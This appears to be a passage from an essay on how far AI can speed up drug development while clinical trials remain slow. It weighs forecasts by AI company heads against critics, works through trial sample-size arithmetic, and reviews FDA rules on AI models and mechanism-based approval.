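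If this were the only reason to value understanding, it might matter less as AI improves. Jeannot compares what science might become to chess, where engines beat every human player and even grandmasters can't always say why a move is good. People trust the move because the engine wins. If AI systems could find each new drug, predict its side effects and detect their own mistakes, doctors might have as little need for theories as passengers have to understand a jet engine. For now, though, the practical case for human understanding remains strong. Someone has to understand the engine when it fails, and the orbit experiment shows that an excellent predictor can easily lack knowledge that would carry over to a new problem.

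The other reason is that understanding the world is valuable in itself. Deutsch thinks explanation is the purpose of science, and that calling prediction its purpose is like saying a spaceship exists to burn fuel. If a machine found a cure for every disease but nobody ever learned how the cures worked, patients would have everything they wanted from medicine, but many people would feel that science had left something unfinished. Most of us don't know in any detail how antibiotics work, but we may be glad that somebody does, and it is less clear whether we would be as glad if only a machine did.

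Someone who values understanding in this way should still not withhold a treatment from patients for that reason. Suppose a new drug has passed good trials and would save 10,000 lives a year, and scientists need five years to explain it. They would find the explanation at about the same time whether or not doctors used the drug in the meantime, but if doctors waited, up to 50,000 people would die. Only a practical concern, such as a danger that an explanation might reveal, could justify even part of that delay.

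The value of understanding gives us a reason to pay for the five years of research. A company whose drug already sells well has little incentive to fund this work unless it hopes to develop a better drug, so much of the money would have to come from governments and charities.

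## How fast can AI change medicine if every treatment must still pass trials?

If doctors should use a drug once it has passed good trials, even if nobody can explain how it works, the speed of medical progress depends heavily on the speed of trials. Some of the most prominent people in AI expect progress that seems far faster than current trials would allow.

### Forecasts from Anthropic and DeepMind

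Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology, has made the most detailed forecast. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. These copies would plan experiments and direct laboratories as well as analyse data, and could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", counting from when such AI first exists.

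Amodei's reason is that a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial version since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks hundreds of similar discoveries may be waiting for someone to make the connection, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. But cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments can't start until others finish. Amodei is therefore "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one.

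In November 2026, Amodei went further in a video for potential Anthropic investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In the essay, he had expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing such diseases within ten years is impossible.

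Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar forecast in 2025. In the medical innovation podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen quote him as saying that "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", perhaps within the next decade or so. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long the whole of a drug's development takes, from first idea to pharmacy, and most of that time is spent testing it in people. AI may well design a molecule in weeks, but testing whether it prevents dementia would take much longer.

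Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, and described good results from tests that come before human trials. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026) noted on 4 December that Isomorphic had not yet begun a trial in people. Both men lead companies that benefit when investors believe these forecasts, so their arguments deserve a close look. Amodei's argument about trials is better than his critics sometimes allow.

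### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so investigators need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, they can find out much faster. Regulators cleared the first mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months, and Amodei thinks they should have done it in two. If a drug needs about a year from start to finish, and companies can test many at once and succeed within a few attempts, medicine could change radically in 5 to 10 years.

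Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, replied in 2026 with *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. It quotes Amodei as telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year. But in Patel's published transcript, Patel, not Amodei, says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says that trials will go much faster than we are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Amodei's essay also gives a figure of about a year, so Teslo's objection still applies to him.

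She objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may raise that figure. But however good the drug is, investigators still have to recruit patients, ship it to hospitals and wait for its effects to appear.

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mainly affects women after the menopause, is Teslo's best example. Researchers can imitate it by removing a rat's ovaries, and drugs that strengthen the rat's bones usually strengthen a woman's too, so 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, against an average of 57.8% across all diseases. The FDA's public guide puts the average much lower, at 25–30%, but osteoporosis drugs do far better by either estimate. The trials are still slow despite their high success rate. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five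 years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

Teslo is right about chance of success, but Amodei's argument depends more on a third quantity, the size of the benefit. For a trial that counts how many patients suffer some bad outcome, statisticians can estimate the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

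Here *p*₁ is the share of patients who suffer the outcome on the old treatment and *p*₂ is the share on the new one. The number 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. Because the difference is squared, a drug with twice the benefit needs only about a quarter as many patients. Four invented trials show how much this matters:

| New drug | Bad outcome on old treatment | Bad outcome on new drug | Patients in each group |
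|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug with a small benefit | 50% die within a year | 45% | about 1,560 |
| Cancer drug with a huge benefit | 50% die within a year | 10% | about 17 |
| Slightly better osteoporosis drug | 1.5% break a hip within three years | 1% | about 7,700 |
| Perfect osteoporosis drug | 1.5% break a hip within three years | 0% | about 515 |

The cancer examples support Amodei. A hospital could recruit 34 patients in a few weeks but would then have to wait much of a year to see who survived.

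The osteoporosis examples support Teslo's argument. Existing drugs already prevent many fractures, and most patients won't break a hip in the next three years anyway, so even a good new drug would only slightly reduce the number of fractures. The third trial would need about 15,400 people, close to the size of the real trials. Even a perfect drug would need a trial of about 1,000 people for three years, or about 3,000 for one year.

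The COVID-19 vaccines could be tested unusually quickly because the virus was spreading fast and protection began within weeks. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people, and investigators could tell that the vaccine worked after 170 of them fell ill, because 162 of those had received the placebo. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, investigators would have to give it to people who are still well and wait years for some of them to develop the disease. Even the vaccine trials were too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, which doctors noticed, mostly in young men, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

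Slow trials also affect which diseases companies choose to work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early measurements in place of survival for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. If AI makes good candidates cheaper to find but trials stay slow, companies will probably test the candidates whose benefits show up soonest, and patients with slow diseases such as osteoporosis will wait longest.

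### Ten times faster, but for which part?

If trials stay the same, AI can speed up only part of the process of developing a drug. Suppose scientists need four years to find a drug and test it in the laboratory. Testing it in people then takes seven years, which MIT Technology Review gives as typical, and regulators need another year to review the results, for a total of 12 years. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, that stage takes about five months and the total falls to 8.4 years, so patients get the drug only 30% sooner.

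Now suppose AI also halves the number of failures, so that 55 of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed instead of 10. For a drug that was going to succeed anyway, nothing changes, and it still takes 8.4 years. But most diseases need several attempts. If only one company is working on a disease and it starts each attempt after the last one fails, it can expect nine failures before its first success at today's rate, and fewer than one at the new rate. Suppose each failed drug spends three years in human trials before the company gives up:

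| | A drug that succeeds | Average wait for a disease's first successful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 years | 75 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 years | 39 years |
| Discovery ten times faster, half as many failures | 8.4 years | 11 years |

In this example, reducing failures helps more than speeding up discovery. If failures halved and discovery stayed at its old speed, the average wait would be about 18 years, less than half the wait with fast discovery alone. For most diseases the real wait is somewhere between the two columns, because several companies try at once. With ten independent candidates in trials at the same time, the chance that at least one works is 65% even at today's 10% success rate (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But candidates for the same disease often rely on the same theory, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

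The forecasters are therefore right that AI could bring a lot of progress without any change to trials, if it makes drugs fail less often. But in Phase 2, AI-discovered drugs have so far done only about as well as others. Newsroom America reports that Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, wants to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage studies. Boshoff says that AI is already helping, but gradually: "This isn't solved in a day by AI."

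The timeline also shows how ambitious Amodei's latest forecast is. If a drug takes at least 8.4 years, companies would have to start work by about mid-2028 on the drugs that would end cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness by late 2036. Nearly all of these drugs would have to work the first time. They would also have to reach patients, which Amodei told Patel can take much longer than the science. Polio vaccines have existed for decades, but health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places.

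Running more trials at once would help only while there are enough patients to fill them. Suppose 5,000 people with a certain disease are willing to join a trial each year, and each Phase 3 trial needs 1,000 of them. Then companies can start only five such trials a year, whether AI finds five good candidates or fifty. Amodei thinks the pipeline "will get jammed up" at the regulators too.

Companies also can't run every trial at once if they need the results of one to design the next. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development learn from laboratory and animal data, which often don't predict what happens in people. To predict reliably what will help patients, the systems need more human data, which means more trials. If each round of results takes two years, a company gets five rounds in a decade, however fast its computers are. Teslo would therefore speed up small early trials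 first. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most of these trials and the regulator only has to be notified. People in the industry told Teslo that hospitals there can start trials about twice as fast as hospitals in the US.

Trials are not the only cause of delay. In the 1990s, researchers tested the drug xanomeline in people with Alzheimer's. It did not slow their mental decline much, but it unexpectedly reduced hallucinations and delusions, which suggested that it might help people with schizophrenia. But its developers put it aside because it also caused vomiting and stomach pain. As Dattani and Trefethen explain, other researchers later worked out that xanomeline acts on the same family of receptors in the brain and in the gut. They added a second drug, trospium, which blocks those receptors in the gut but hardly enters the brain. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia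 in 2024. Patients waited decades for somebody to understand a side effect and think of a remedy. An AI system that had read the right papers might have suggested the combination much earlier.

### What shorter trials ask us to take on trust

Some delays in trials are administrative, and AI can shorten them by helping companies draft documents, choose hospitals and find suitable patients. Anthropic says that its software has cut the time to write a trial report from months to minutes. Investigators still treat the same number of patients and follow them for just as long, so these savings require very little trust in AI, but they also can't make a three-year trial much shorter.

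If investigators could use bone density as a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting for fractures, they could finish an osteoporosis trial sooner and with far fewer patients. Teslo would like regulators to accept more surrogates, and thinks AI could help find them by comparing data from many trials. The main obstacles, in her view, are institutional. Scientists spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as an endpoint, partly because different companies held the data and none had much reason to pay for something its competitors could also use.

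With a surrogate, we have to trust that a drug which improves the measurement will also help the patient, and CAST and torcetrapib show that such a drug can instead do serious harm. Fluoride, similarly, made bone denser without making it stronger. In a trial published in 1990, it raised the density of women's spines by about 35%, but those taking it had roughly three times as many fractures outside the spine as those on the placebo. Bone density seems to be a good guide for the drugs doctors use now, but the evidence for that may not apply to an AI-discovered drug that builds bone in an unknown way.

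A small trial can show that a drug works without ruling out serious harms. In the invented cancer trial with 17 patients in each group, the benefit would be obvious, but even if none of the 17 on the drug suffered a particular serious harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as 16%. People who are dying may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent heart disease should not. Investigators can also start a large trial and stop it early if the drug is clearly working. Teslo mentions this option but doesn't think it solves the general problem. Stopping early also gives investigators less time to notice late harms, and they are more likely to stop when luck has made the drug look better than it is.

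Amodei believes the approval system has too much "superstructure" left over from "an era of drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects", and that the benefits of AI-designed drugs will be much clearer. He may be right about the benefits, but regulators can't tell which drugs work that well until somebody tests them, and a company will always think its own drug does. Regulators could promise quick approval to any drug that shows a very large benefit in a fair trial, which would reward excellent drugs without assuming that AI produces them.

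### Virtual patients

Michael Levitt expects that within a decade researchers will be able to test a drug on 1,000 simulated patients who differ in genes, age and background. He thinks such models could also help doctors choose the right patients for each drug, People's Daily Online reports. Many medicines work for only about 60% of the people who take them, and he believes better selection could raise this to 90%. Daniela Rhodes, his fellow panellist, calls the idea "science fiction still", because researchers know too little about how people of different ages and sexes react to drugs. Levitt agrees that the main obstacle is a lack of clinical data, and that a model might be unable to make predictions for patients with rare conditions.

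A thousand virtual patients are also much weaker evidence than a thousand real ones. Each real patient in a trial is a separate test of the drug, but virtual patients all come from the same model. If its developers have left out the way a drug damages the liver, no virtual patient will show that damage. Simulating a million of them would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

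Simulation can replace some testing, as it has in diabetes. Researchers have modelled how the body handles sugar and insulin for more than 30 years. In 2008, the FDA accepted one such simulator in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Scientists already understood the biology well and could check the simulator against measurements from real patients. Companies still had to test the pumps in people afterwards. For a disease that nobody understands, a model would have to learn from data alone, and for a new kind of drug there might be almost no data.

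The simplest defence of unexplained treatments is that real patients took them and got better, so how they were found doesn't matter. If trials replaced real patients with ones simulated by a black-box model, that defence would no longer work, because we would have to trust the AI's reasoning.

A safer way to use the same technology is to have a model predict, before a trial begins, how each real patient would do without the drug. Investigators then randomise patients as usual and compare each result with the prediction, which removes some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with actual outcomes, the trial needs only about 1 − *r*² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number by a quarter. If the model turns out to be useless, the trial needs as many patients as usual. The comparison is still fair because investigators assign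 the drug by chance, so nobody has to understand or trust the model.

### What regulators ask for

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug is both safe and effective, but not to explain how it works. An AI-discovered drug could therefore be sold with "mechanism unknown" on its label if its trials were good enough.

The FDA treats AI models differently when a company wants to use their output as evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, it proposed that companies first state exactly what question a model is meant to answer, then consider how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a company uses a model to decide which trial patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. If nothing else informs the decision, the company needs very strong evidence that the model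 is accurate. In another example, a model that checks whether vials contain the right amount of medicine requires less evidence because the factory also measures samples in the ordinary way.

The draft doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so a company doesn't have to explain how its software found a molecule. This distinction is sensible because trials of the molecule protect patients, and a model that replaces part of a trial removes part of that protection. But the rules are still developing. In August 2026, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi wrote for the Petrie-Flom Center that the FDA had begun to issue guidance on AI and needed to move much faster.

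The FDA's new default of one pivotal trial instead of two will save companies a lot of money, at least when they can explain their drugs. The change may save less time than expected, because companies often run their two Phase 3 trials in parallel, as Takeda did with zasocitinib.

### When an explanation replaces a trial

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby called KJ Muldoon a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. KJ had inherited a severe shortage of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to get rid of ammonia. About half of babies with this condition die early. The treatment was meant to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA. Afterwards, he could eat more protein and needed less of the medicine that controlled his ammonia. Nobody could have run an ordinary trial of the treatment, because hardly anyone else has the same mutation.

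The FDA has since proposed a route to approval for treatments like KJ's, called the plausible mechanism framework. Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, the officials who announced the single-trial default, described the idea in November 2025. Scientists have to know the genetic or molecular cause of the disease and design the treatment to act on it. They also need good records of what happens to untreated patients, and evidence that the treatment changed its target and that the patients who received it improved.

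Under the framework, patients still have to get better, and understanding mainly takes the place of the comparison group. Suppose only 5% of untreated patients ever improve. If three patients receive a treatment and all three improve, the chance that this would have happened anyway is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). If half of untreated patients improve, the chance is 1 in 8, and three improvements are weak evidence that the treatment works. So the approach makes most sense for diseases with a predictable course, such as many severe genetic diseases.

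It is much weaker on safety. An editing tool may also change DNA in the wrong place, which could cause cancer years later, and doctors can't undo the change. If five patients receive a treatment and none has a particular serious reaction, the risk of that reaction could still be as high as 45%. Doctors can learn more from other patients who received the same tool aimed at a different mutation, but then they have to trust that the difference doesn't matter. Witcher's *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?* calls this the first regulatory guidance to base risk analysis mainly on mechanisms instead of data. Many of the famous drug disasters came from effects outside the intended mechanism, so there is good reason to limit the route to people with few alternatives.

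The details of the FDA's plausible mechanism framework are still unsettled. The bioethicists Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe sent the agency comments on its draft guidance in April, according to Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). In July, Life Science Leader's *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines* (2026) still described the framework as a draft that gave individualised genetic treatments a clearer path to market but left questions open. RAPS's *Experts discusses need to modernize evidentiary models in rare diseases* reports a proposal to combine the framework with statistical methods for inferring cause and effect, which could help when there are too few patients for an ordinary trial. In October, the FDA presented a wider plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. One analyst thought the plan might make approvals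 less of a "guessing game" for investors, according to Kristin Jensen's *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026).

A treatment that nobody can explain can't take this route. If a company's AI found a cure for a rare disease but not the disease's cause, the company would have to find enough patients for a conventional trial or persuade the FDA in some other way. For such diseases, an explanation may be the quickest way to get a treatment to patients, so people who want AI to cure disease fast have a practical reason to want AI that can help find causes.

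### Matching the evidence to the uncertainty

Epstein and Niazi would extend the same reasoning to all drugs. They want the FDA to say which uncertainty each major piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. The agency should accept a validated model, laboratory data, patient records or a small study if that can settle the question, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can, however much confidence the company's software assigns to its prediction.

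A biosimilar is a near copy of a biological medicine that doctors already use. Chemists can compare the two in detail, and once they have shown that both have the same structure and act in the same way, a large trial may add almost nothing. At the other extreme is an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. Only a trial can show whether that drug helps, even if the theory looks convincing in a computer model.

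Epstein and Niazi also propose safeguards. Developers should test any model used to support approval against real patient outcomes, not only against other models. Reviewers should be able to see the model's training data, its assumptions and the ways it fails. Companies should not be allowed to use sophisticated mathematics to disguise weak trial results, and monitoring should continue after approval. An opaque model could meet most of these conditions, because people can measure where a model fails without knowing why. Niazi has a professional interest in the question, since he develops biological drugs and has argued for dropping some biosimilar trials. But the FDA has been moving in the same direction.

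The proposal would speed up approval of well-understood drugs. It is harder to apply to unexplained drugs, because somebody has to list the uncertainties first. Before the ILLUMINATE trial, a reviewer might have asked whether torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, whether it prevented heart attacks and how much it raised blood pressure. Few would have thought to ask whether it would increase deaths from infection, but more patients died of infections in the torcetrapib group than in the comparison group. A large randomised trial can reveal harms that nobody has thought of, as long as investigators count every death and serious illness.

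A regulator could treat a missing explanation as a separate source of uncertainty. For an unexplained drug that helps people who would otherwise soon die, a small trial might be enough at first, with every later patient's results going into a public record. For an unexplained pill that healthy people would take for decades, the company would need to run a large trial that counted deaths and keep some patients in their randomised groups after approval. AI might find such a pill quickly, but it would still take years to learn whether long-term use was safe.
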